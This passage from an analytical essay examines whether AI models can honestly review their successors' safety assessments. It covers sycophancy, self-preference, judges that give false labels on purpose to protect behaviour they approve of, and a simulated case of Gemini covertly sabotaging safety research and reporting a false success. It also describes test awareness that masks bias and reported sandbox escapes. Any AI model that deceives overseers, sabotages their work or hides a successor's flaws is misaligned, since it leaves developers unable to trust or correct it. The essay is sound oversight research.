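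The other criticism was that the section on pilot use understated a measured problem. Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them, and internal measurements suggested that it did this at an elevated rate. A reviewer trying to please the authors would have had good reason to omit this criticism.

The published section on pilot use still gives no figures for the pattern. Anthropic mentions the retractions only as a user complaint and adds that alignment issues were not a major theme of the feedback. Anthropic may have strengthened this passage after the review, but outsiders do not have the earlier draft. They also don't know whether "elevated" means slightly above normal or several times as high.

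The review ends with a statement that Anthropic made revisions in response to it. Anthropic says the whole text is the report that Mythos 5 suggested, so the model must have written that statement before the revisions existed, unless someone edited the text afterwards or showed the model a later draft. Anthropic presumably confirmed the revisions by publishing the statement, but it does not list them. Anthropic says it plans to analyse settings with several agents and develop new measures of overconfidence.

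### How much the criticism proves

The simplest argument against sycophancy is that all three reviews criticise the draft, but a subtly sycophantic reviewer might write much the same review as an honest one. The prompts asked for shortfalls, so a reviewer could please Anthropic by finding some. Anthropic also described the reviews of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as experimental sources of additional assurance, and readers are more likely to believe a favourable review with a few reservations than one with none.

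Suppose a reader thinks the reviewer is equally likely to be honest or sycophantic, and that an honest reviewer would criticise the draft 95% of the time. If a sycophantic reviewer would criticise it only 10% of the time, a critical review raises the probability of honesty from 50% to about 90%. If a sycophantic reviewer would criticise it 80% of the time, the probability rises only to 54%. Criticism is therefore good evidence against crude flattery, but does little to rule out subtler flattery.

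The content of the criticism is more informative, and the time-pressure remark is the strongest evidence of candour. A reviewer with access to Slack may see when colleagues want to launch and what they hope the assessment will conclude. Mythos Preview probably learned about the rush from Slack discussions. It did not soften its review as a result, and it told readers to consider the rush when weighing the conclusions. It did not recommend a delay, but Anthropic had not asked it about the release.

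Neither of the later reviews advises readers to discount the conclusions, though one of the weaknesses recurred. When Anthropic compared the worst behaviour of Opus 4.8 with that of Mythos Preview, it acknowledged that Opus 4.8 had been used less internally before release, which could have made it look better. Mythos Preview's published review does not mention this limitation, perhaps because the card already did.

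The prompt may also have made a favourable verdict more likely. In it, Anthropic wrote that it would like the section to be "a broadly accurate summary", and Mythos Preview called the Opus 4.8 draft "a broadly accurate and candid summary". The similar wording may just be a direct answer to the question, but Sharma and colleagues found that assistants praised the same text more when the user claimed to like it. Here, Anthropic had written the text and said it hoped the text was accurate.

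The reviewers had also helped produce some of the evidence. Mythos Preview was one of the two investigators in the audit of Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5 judged the audit of Opus 5. Mythos 5 criticised the Opus 5 audit's limited coverage of multi-agent settings, but neither reviewer questioned the quality of its own probing or scoring in its published review.

An honest reviewer could still miss a serious problem, because its task was to compare the draft with what people inside the company knew. Suppose staff had discarded the runs in which the invented successor switched off its logging tool, and nobody had discussed them since. The reviewer could truthfully say that the draft matched the internal discussion, and the incidents would remain hidden.

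The text Claude reviewed also did not include Anthropic's formal rating of catastrophic risk. For Opus 5, the "very low" rating for alignment risk is in a separate chapter on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. The prompt attached only the alignment section.

As far as outsiders know, none of the three reviews changed an overall verdict. Anthropic later changed its rating from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to the cybersecurity incidents. It kept the "low" rating for Opus 5.5 in September. Mythos 5.2 received the same rating in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

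Findings about later models gave some support to Mythos Preview's caution about evaluation awareness. Opus 5 said it suspected a test less often than several earlier models did, but Anthropic could not clearly explain why. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 then said so more often than any other recent Claude model. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic thinks this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

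### How outside readers responded

*Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* calls the review the most unexpected passage in the card and credits Anthropic for printing it verbatim. It also praises the company's account of its own limitations as more accurate than any outside summary, and recommends that people who depend on the model read the relevant sections directly.

The essay is more critical of Anthropic's response to the problems. The suppression experiment had linked part of the model's honesty to its awareness of being tested, and the reviewer had warned that the results were not fully explained. Anthropic released the model without making clear which findings would have stopped the release. The essay argues that signals which once called for independent judgement are becoming routine parts of the release process. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview as a reviewer nine days after withholding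 it from general release.

It is reasonable to worry that a developer that regularly prints a critical paragraph may come to feel that it has dealt with the criticism, and that readers may get used to seeing one. But without the review, outsiders would probably not have learned that the authors wanted more time, and could not have asked why they didn't get it.

In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that the model's everyday safety was solid and similar to Opus 4.6's. That is close to Anthropic's view, but he was commenting on Anthropic's card, so his agreement adds little independent evidence about the model.

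Mowshowitz was much harsher about part of a later assessment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he accepts Anthropic's "low" rating for misalignment risk but cites METR's findings to dispute its conclusion on a separate threat from AI autonomy. His heading accuses Anthropic of gaslighting its readers. None of the three Claude reviews uses language like this, though they cover a different part of the card. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 could read Anthropic's Slack, which Mowshowitz can't. But Anthropic chose the questions they answered and decided what to publish, while Mowshowitz makes both choices himself.

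### What Anthropic would have to publish

Outsiders cannot compare the reviews with Anthropic's internal discussions. The company has good reasons not to publish its Slack channels, which contain commercial secrets and probably details that would help people misuse its models. Outsiders could still learn a lot from other records about whether the reviews are candid.

The most useful document would be the draft the reviewer read, marked with every later change. Readers could then see whether Anthropic strengthened the pilot-use section for Opus 5 or fixed only the inconsistent references to model versions that Mythos 5 also reported.

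Anthropic could also publish the reviewer's full answer, redacted where necessary. The prompts for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 asked for an assessment of the draft and a short summary suitable for publication. If the reviewer was frank in the longer answer and milder in the summary, readers of the card saw only the milder version.

Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview wrote a different review of Opus 4.8 without the instruction about earlier reviews, and Anthropic had a good reason to prefer a fresh one. But a developer that can repeat a review can also choose which result to publish. If a reviewer raises a serious objection in half its attempts, the chance that at least one of four attempts omits it is about 94%. Releasing every attempt, with its prompt, would show whether the published review was typical.

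These records would still not show whether the reviewer had overlooked or played down something in the internal discussions. To check this, Anthropic would need to let an outside expert read the same draft and channels under a confidentiality agreement. The expert would list the most serious concerns before seeing Claude's review, and Anthropic would publish a comparison of the list and the review, with sensitive details removed. For the Opus 4.7 card, this comparison could have shown whether the time-pressure remark was the worst thing in the discussions or only the worst thing Mythos Preview mentioned.

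## Other reasons an AI may clear its successor, and how to tell them apart

An expert who read the internal discussions might find that a Claude reviewer had left out a serious concern, but would still not know why. The reviewer may have wanted to please the authors. It may also have favoured a model from its own family, shared that model's mistakes, tried to protect it, or lacked the skill to see the problem. A developer needs to know the reason, because hiding the release date might make a sycophantic reviewer more candid but wouldn't help one that can't understand the log.

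### Favouring its own family

Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to score its own or its family's output too high. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then asked each model to compare its summaries with those by people and by the other two models. All three disproportionately favoured their own. GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from the rest with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better or worse at recognising their own writing, self-preference rose and fell with that ability.

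The researchers also swapped the names showing who wrote each summary. On one of the two collections of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then preferred the summary labeled with their own name, although they had not written it. The swap made no clear difference on the other collection or with Llama 2. The models were also inconsistent judges, with GPT-4 reversing 25% of its choices when it saw the same two summaries in the opposite order, and Llama 2 reversing 89%.

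A judge that prefers its own work may be right to. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate self-preference, where the judge's own answer is better, from harmful self-preference, where it is worse. Much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate. The harmful kind persisted mainly on tasks the judge had got wrong. Stronger models made fewer errors, but showed more harmful self-preference when they did err. If this carries over to safety assessment, a predecessor that would have switched off the logging tool itself is especially unsuited to judge a successor for doing so.

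Anthropic tested its own models as judges of safe behaviour and published the results with Mythos Preview. A small Haiku-class model produced the transcripts, some of which contained serious misconduct, such as misleading the user. The judges scored each transcript from 0 to 10 after being told that it came from either Claude or another frontier model. Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient towards transcripts labelled as Claude's, especially if its instructions included a reminder that it was Claude too. The difference was less than 0.2 points for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, it was less than 0.1 and not significantly different from zero.

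In the same test, Anthropic later found no measurable bias in Opus 4.8 but a small, statistically significant one in Opus 4.7, which reached 0.4 points in one variant. This bias probably doesn't explain why Opus 4.8 did so well in the constitution test, which Opus 4.7 graded. All four models compared were Claude models, so general leniency towards Claude would have raised all their scores.

These differences are small, but they are averages. An average difference of 0.4 points could mean that the judge added 0.4 points to every transcript, or that it added four points to one transcript in ten and scored the rest fairly. The second pattern would be much worse if the generous scores went to the most serious misconduct. The transcripts were also labeled only as coming from "Claude" or another model, and no judge was told that it was scoring its own successor shortly before release.

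Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to measure self-preference, typically by asking a model to choose the best of several research abstracts of similar quality, one of which was supposedly its own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of the four Claude models in their case study. Claude Sonnet 4 became less biased when it could reason for longer, with the biggest drop between medium and high effort. This was because it more often noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, not because it spread its choices more evenly. A predecessor that declined to assess its successor would leave the developer without a report, which is inconvenient but safer than a biased report.

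### Sharing the successor's mistakes

Suppose the successor is instructed to keep the test machine tidy and takes this as permission to switch off the logging tool. The predecessor, which had similar training, interprets the instructions the same way and scores the episode as reasonable. It would give the same score if the label named another company's model, so changing the label would not expose the mistake.

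Anthropic's self-preference test therefore can't rule out shared errors. It varied the label on transcripts from a small model unlike any of the judges, so that no judge could recognise its own work. This suited measuring the effect of a label, but it left out the close resemblance between a predecessor and its successor. Anthropic cites the test as evidence that Opus 4.7's biases did little to raise the constitution scores, but the test does not address Anthropic's own caveat about a model that reasons like its grader.

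Measuring shared errors is harder than it sounds, because two accurate models will agree most of the time even if they have nothing in common. A standard measure called error consistency corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Suppose a predecessor and a second judge each assess 90% of transcripts correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 94%, their error consistency is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. They are then both wrong on 7% of transcripts, rather than the 1% a developer would expect if they treated the second judge as an independent check.

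Goel, Strüber and colleagues refined this measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their version takes the models' confidence into account and doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement. They then had nine judge models, working without an answer key, mark 39 models' free-text answers to difficult exam questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, and the correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84.

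Part of that correlation arises because good models resemble good judges. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained significant for all nine. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

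The judges were all fairly small by current standards, and the bias was weaker in the larger ones. But Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A judge from another developer may therefore share more of the predecessor's blind spots than one would expect.

### Protecting behaviour it approves of

A predecessor could also understand a problem and choose not to report it. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave judge models 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Some instructions involved mass surveillance, and others involved experiments meant to distress AI systems. The judges only had to say whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct label was always "non-compliant".

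In one version, the prompt added that the developer would use transcripts with this label to train future models out of such behaviour. Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time and Opus 4.8 74.4% of the time. When the prompt said instead that "compliant" transcripts would be the bad examples, the error rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. The transcripts were the same, so the judges were responding to how the developer would use the label. In some of their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the model had refused, then chose the false label so that future models would keep the behaviour.

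This is nearly the opposite of sycophancy, because the judges went against the people who had asked for the label. In Cotra's terms it is closer to scheming, although many people would applaud the refusals the judges were defending. The experiment doesn't show that the judges would also protect a successor that had hidden its actions from its developers.

A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, mostly because the model then gave no usable label in 75.6% of cases. Lynch and colleagues say that most of these were deliberate refusals. When the researchers added an official option to decline, most Claude judges used it, but they still gave the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of cases under the original definition. Models from four other developers had error rates of 1.1% to 14.4% in the first version of the experiment. Comparing these rates with Claude's is unfair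 to Claude, because the researchers had picked transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

The same researchers found that Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged safety research in a simulation. The fictional project aimed to remove a model's ability to report on its own inner states. Gemini had objected, and the project leader had overruled it. In the main example, it secretly made the experiment ineffective, reported a successful run, and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked pointed questions about the result. Gemini intervened covertly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another eight. Only one of the other 11 models made a covert change, in a single run.

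Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the failures happen in ordinary use. The researchers worry most about a combination of the two results, in which one model sabotages an experiment and the model reviewing the transcript does not report it because it shares the objection.

### Missing the problem

Anthropic argues that lack of skill explains fewer omissions than it used to. When an early Claude model left out an important fact, it had probably failed to notice it. Recent models are increasingly likely to notice such a fact and leave it out anyway, perhaps because they focus too narrowly on the task or because dealing with the fact would be inconvenient.

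Lack of skill is still a likely reason for clearing a successor when the dossier is long and technical. Gupta and colleagues warn that a judge model may be unable to tell whether code works or whether another model really finished a task. When their best judge disagreed sharply with human raters, the transcript was sometimes highly technical or full of jargon. Successors are also usually more capable than their predecessors, so a predecessor will often have to judge work it could not have done. According to *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, a model's accuracy as a judge depends strongly on how well it does the task itself.

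A developer can partly check for this by asking the predecessor afterwards to list every setting the successor changed, without mentioning logging, since that would be a hint. If the logging tool is on the list, the predecessor was able to find the change, and the developer should look for another reason why it was missing from the report.

### A paired test

A developer could tell some of these causes apart by giving one assessor the same evidence several times and changing only what it is told about that evidence. Nobody appears to have published such a test for successor assessments, so what follows is a proposal.

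The test needs a dossier with a planted defect that the assessor ought to report. The logging incident would work, placed among a few hundred pages of results. The assessor writes a one-page summary for a release meeting. Raters who don't know which instructions the assessor received then record whether the summary presents the incident as a main finding.

The test uses three forms of the instructions. One states that the developers hope to release the model on Thursday, another states that they suspect it has a serious flaw, and the third mentions no wish or suspicion. The test pairs each form with two labels, making six versions. One label describes the model as the assessor's successor, and the other describes it as a model that the company has licensed from a rival and plans to sell under its own name. Because of the licence, the same people want the same release under both labels, so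 changing the label does not change the client.

| Cause | When the stated wish changes | When the label changes | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The verdict follows the wish | Little change | It also becomes harsher when the developers say they want a reason to delay |
| Self-preference | Little change | Milder for the successor | It stays milder whatever the developers plan to do with the verdict |
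| Intent to protect the successor | Little change, unless candour would win trust | Milder for the successor | It changes with the planned use of the verdict |
| Shared errors | The flaw is missed or excused throughout | Little change | The assessor finds equally difficult flaws that its own family seldom has |
| Lack of skill | The flaw is missed throughout | Little change | The assessor misses those flaws as well |

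The six versions alone can't distinguish self-preference from an intent to protect the successor, or shared errors from lack of skill. The last column of the table lists extra tests that might do so. The test for intent is based on the mislabelling experiment, in which the researchers kept the transcript fixed and changed only what would happen to the label.

The developer should also run all six versions on a copy of the dossier with the flaw removed. Otherwise, an assessor that reports a flaw whenever its reader is suspicious would look better at finding flaws than it is. Gupta and colleagues caution that Bloom can't guarantee that two test cases differ by exactly one word, so a fixed dossier is safer.

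### Why the result may be hard to read

Most assessors probably have more than one of these faults. Suppose the developer runs each version 100 times and counts the summaries that present the logging incident as a main finding.

| Label | Developers hope to release | No stated wish | Developers suspect a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assessor's successor | 50 | 70 | 85 |
| A rival's model | 60 | 80 | 95 |

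In these invented results, the assessor reports the flaw without playing it down 35 more times in 100 for a suspicious reader than for a hopeful one, whether or not the model is labelled as its successor. That difference points to sycophancy. The assessor also does this 10 fewer times in 100 when the model is labelled as its successor, whatever the reader wants, which points to self-preference or an intent to protect the successor. Even with a suspicious reader and no successor label, it misses the flaw or plays it down five times in 100, perhaps for lack of skill.

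The 10-point label effect has a margin of error of about 7 points. With only 20 runs of each version, the margin would be about 15 points, and the effect could easily be chance. The clearest sign of sycophancy is the 20-point drop between the neutral instructions and the hopeful ones. The rise under suspicion is weaker evidence, because an assessor that knows its reader suspects a flaw has good reason to search harder. The hopeful instructions should state only a wish, because an honest assessor might reasonably become less worried if they also said that earlier tests had found nothing.

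Two faults can also offset each other. An assessor might favour its own family but become stricter when a label reminds it of the conflict of interest, so that the label seems to have no effect. It might also refuse to assess its successor, as Sonnet 4 sometimes refused to judge its own work, so the developer should count refusals separately. The flaw has to be moderately hard to find, because every assessor would report a blatant flaw and none would find a very obscure one, so the six counts would be the same whatever the assessor's faults. Planting several flaws of different difficulty would help.

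The neutral version isn't entirely neutral either. When Lynch and colleagues removed the sentence about how the developer would use the label, Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label 27.8% of the time. The rest of the prompt said that it was working in a training pipeline. That may have been enough of a clue to the label's use, although the researchers found no mention of it in the reasoning they inspected. Likewise, an assessor that reads about a new model and a release meeting can guess that somebody wants to release the model.

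An assessor that recognises the test is a more serious problem. Gupta and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself less when it showed signs of knowing it was being tested, and the measured bias rose slightly when they excluded the conversations with the strongest signs. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of test awareness, and its rate of blackmail in a simulated scenario rose from 0% to about 7%.

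Test awareness could make a sycophantic assessor look honest. If it realises that someone has planted a flaw, it can infer that this person wants the flaw found, whatever the instructions say about Thursday. It would then report the incident in all six versions to please them. An assessor trying to protect its successor would have reason to do the same, since a good result would persuade the developer to trust its next report. A developer could make the test harder to recognise by using a real incident from an older model and mixing the dossier in with ordinary work. A large difference between the versions would still be strong evidence of a fault, but identical verdicts could come from an honest assessor or from one that had spotted the test.

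## What a clean report is worth to a developer in a hurry

A paired test would tell a developer how often an assessor reports a planted flaw when its readers hope for good news. The developer would still have to decide how much a clean report on a real successor should reassure them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer:

P(flaw, given a clean report) = P(flaw) × P(clean report, given a flaw) / P(clean report)

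### A thousand successors

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that out of 1,000 successor models, 100 have a serious flaw, such as a habit of switching off the tools that record their actions, and the other 900 are sound. A neutral assessor flags 80% of the flawed models and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. A sycophantic assessor flags only 40% of the flawed models and 2% of the sound ones.

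| | Neutral assessor | Sycophantic assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models with a clean report | 20 | 60 |
| Sound models with a clean report | 810 | 882 |
| **Chance of a flaw after a clean report** | **2.4%** | **6.4%** |
| Flawed models with a warning | 80 | 40 |
| Sound models with a warning | 90 | 18 |
| **Chance of a flaw after a warning** | **47%** | **69%** |

A clean report from the neutral assessor lowers the estimated chance of a flaw to about a quarter of what it was. A clean report from the sycophantic assessor lowers it only to about two-thirds, because that assessor gives clean reports to 94% of successors, including most of the flawed ones.

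A sycophantic assessor's warnings are worth more because it issues them only at a higher level of suspicion. If both assessors gave every successor a suspicion score out of 100, the neutral one might issue a warning above 50 and the sycophantic one above 70. Few sound models would score over 70, so the higher threshold would remove most of the false alarms but only half of the correct warnings. This advantage depends on the rates chosen for the example. If sycophancy had halved the rates of both correct warnings and false alarms, to 40% and 5%, a warning would still mean a 47% chance of a flaw, and a clean report would leave a 6.6% chance.

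A busy developer might well prefer the sycophantic assessor because it issues 58 warnings instead of 170, and most of those 58 are right. The flaws it misses are harder to notice. About three in 50 successors that it gives clean reports are flawed, compared with about one in 50 for the neutral assessor. A developer that released ten models a year would need five years to make that comparison, and chance could easily hide the difference.

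If the developer knew the assessor's error rates, they could correct the 2.4% figure to 6.4%. They would then have the right level of concern about the 942 successors with clean reports, but they still wouldn't know which 60 were flawed.

### Asking again until the report is clean

A developer who wants good news can do similar damage even with a neutral assessor. Suppose they run three independent reviews of each successor and keep any clean one. A flawed model gets at least one clean report 48.8% of the time (1 − 0.8³), and a sound model almost always does. A model with this kind of clean report has a 5.1% chance of being flawed.

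One clean report and two discarded warnings together imply a 61% chance of a flaw. If the people at the release meeting see only the clean report and assume it was the only review, they will think the chance is 2.4%.

A developer can repeat reviews selectively without intending to. The first review is clean 83% of the time, so the developer usually stops there. After a warning, an engineer can often find a respectable reason to repeat the review, such as an ambiguous prompt or a missing log. A clean review may have had the same problems, but she has less reason to look for them.

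If a developer gets three reports from a sycophantic assessor and keeps any clean one, the chance of a flaw falls only from 10% to 9.4%.

Repeated reviews by the same model are not fully independent, because a model that notices a flaw once will probably notice it again. Selecting a clean report therefore does less harm than the calculation suggests. Rewording the prompt or switching to another company's model makes the reviews more independent, which is normally an advantage but here gives a flawed successor more chances to pass.

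### Five generations of models

Small risks add up when each model helps to assess the next. Suppose each of five generations has a 10% chance of a new serious flaw. If assessors miss 20% of these flaws, each generation has a 2% chance of passing with one, and the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If assessors miss 60%, that chance rises to 1 − 0.94⁵, or 26.6%.

These figures assume that the generations are independent, so a flaw or a missed flaw in one generation doesn't make either more likely in the next. Assessors from one family probably share blind spots, but this changes the total less than one might expect. Suppose one family of assessors in five misses every flaw and the other four miss none. The average miss rate is still 20%, and the chance that at least one flaw passes is 8.2%. But a developer using the family that misses every flaw will miss them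 in all five generations.

A flawed successor may go on to assess the next model, which can make further misses more likely. Suppose the flaw that passes in the first generation is a tendency to reassure, and later assessors inherit it, missing 60% of flaws instead of 20%. The chance that another flaw passes in the next four generations then rises from 7.8% to 21.9%. The 9.6% doesn't change, because no assessor in the chain has a missed flaw until the first one passes.

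A flaw may also last longer if the assessors share it. Suppose each successor inherits the habit of switching off logging tools, perhaps because its developers trained it on the flawed model's work. Four neutral assessors in a row, each with an independent 20% chance of missing the habit, would all miss it 0.16% of the time. Assessors with the same habit might not classify it as a flaw. If each had an independent 90% chance of missing it, all four would miss it 66% of the time.

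### How people receive agreeable advice

Bayes' rule gives the weight a reader should put on a clean report. Readers may put more weight on it than that, especially if they already hoped for the conclusion. In a full study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues measured how people respond to agreeable AI advice about their own conduct.

Researchers found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deception or something illegal. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong, choosing only posts where the community had blamed the poster. On average, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

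Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how agreeable replies affect readers. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. Participants who got agreeable replies rated themselves 25% to 62% more in the right than those who got critical ones, and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were smallest in the live conversations. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement.

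Participants rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the agreeable model more and were 13% more likely to want to use it again. Some described it as "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their view. If a developer let staff choose between two assessors by how useful the reports seemed, it could therefore end up with the more sycophantic one.

Cheng and colleagues also told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the reply less when they were told it came from an AI, but its agreement swayed them just as much. Labeling a safety report as AI-written may therefore do little to make its readers cautious. The study had no neutral condition, partly because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. People at a release meeting might take a neutral sentence about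 a disabled logging tool to mean that someone had looked into it and was satisfied.

The participants were all in the United States, and the subject was personal conflict, in which people strongly want to be right. A release meeting is different because several people read the report, and some of them have the job of objecting. But the people there have often worked on the model for months, and a clean report reflects well on their work.

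### When people check an AI's judgement

A developer might hope that staff will catch whatever the assessor misses. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, published in October 2026, Shi, Christ and colleagues report a large test of people and AI models on this kind of work. They collected 3,957 questions, many similar to those overseers face, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. They recruited 416 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. At least three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

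Without help, the committees were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. They often failed on different questions, and on 12.7% of all questions the committees were right and Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78%.

The researchers then gave people AI help in two forms. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with a short reason for each. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into parts and filled in those it was confident about. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with Sonnet's help and 64.5% with Gemini's, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. The committees' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong alone, and from 36.2% to 21.8% on those Gemini got wrong alone.

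The results for unsafe plans are the most worrying for a release decision. People recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans when working alone, but only 81.2% or 84.9% with help, depending on the method. Help did make them better at recognising safe plans. Seeing several options didn't protect them much either. On the questions about lying models, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on its list was right, people choosing from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't simply deferring to its ranking.

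Shi and colleagues caution that they compared groups of ratings and did not establish that the help caused the difference. Their raters were not safety experts, who may be better at spotting a bad argument and more confident in rejecting it. But expertise takes time to apply. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, experienced judges working in a hurry still accepted more incorrect programs after the model was trained for approval.

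In the invented example, the sycophantic assessor gives 60 flawed successors a clean report. If staff could correct the assessor's mistakes as often as the unaided committees corrected Sonnet's, they would catch 22 of the 60. If they read the report first and did only as well as the people who had Sonnet's help, they would catch 12. These numbers are only an illustration, because safety dossiers are very different from short questions, but a second check loses value when the checker starts from the first checker's answer.

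### The pressure to release

A sycophantic assessor understates risks only if its readers seem to want low estimates. Plenty of public evidence suggests that developers want to release quickly, though much of it comes from unhappy employees and most of it is about OpenAI.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had drastically cut its safety testing. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, as Investing.com noted in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, thought OpenAI should have been growing more cautious. The people involved also described the testing as less thorough, though shorter tests aren't always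 worse, since automated tools can run in a day what once took weeks.

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a *New York Times* investigation reprinted by DT Next, provides more direct evidence. Two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say no extra security followed. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company takes such concerns seriously but recognises "a need to move faster" on security.

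David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, resigned and published his reasons in October 2026. He wrote that OpenAI was not taking enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", according to Reuters' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, made a similar complaint when he left in 2024, according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024).

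Robinson's job gave him a close view of this kind of report, although people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of a company's staff. The executives' emails date from before there was a public disaster to explain.

### Releases that developers held back

Developers sometimes act on bad news. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model had gone beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and had sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's own researchers had raised.

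OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model misreported its own work, even though it was in some ways a better product. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less "lazy", meaning it persisted more when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within authorised limits. A developer that cared only about its launch date could have treated the misreporting as a known issue.

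OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, after a fairly short delay of about seven weeks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) places the launch days before OpenAI's rival Anthropic went public, and during a funding round that valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. Seven weeks may have been enough to fix the problem, but it is also about as long as a company in that position would want to wait. Outsiders can't easily tell which consideration determined the date.

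Bad news can also change the terms of a release without stopping it. In August OpenAI could not rule out that the earlier GPT-6 Astra had reached "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks, the highest level on its scale. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 3 OpenAI released the model, confirmed that the model had reached the critical level, and described stronger protections in its *Safety overview* (2026).

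A developer loses more by pausing when it has rivals. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused some work on its models days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to carry on. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time.

Anthropic later slowed down too. On November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The company had also delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei called the delays costly. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that he described the training delay as a precaution rather than a response to a particular risk. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly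 trained model for AI research, which at least leaves time to find a flaw before that model starts work on its successor.

PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed an open-weight model in July 2025 to allow more safety tests. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall those copies, so it has a strong reason to want the truth about the model. OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days because it hadn't released that model for download.

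Most of these decisions came after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, when another bad release would have been far worse than a delay. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models for 11 days after a further escape in September, and now expects its safety cases to slow its releases, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Developers seem to want good news less when missing bad news has recently hurt them. A predecessor model may not know this, since it learned about AI companies from text written before its training ended, and it could keep offering reassurance that developers no longer want.

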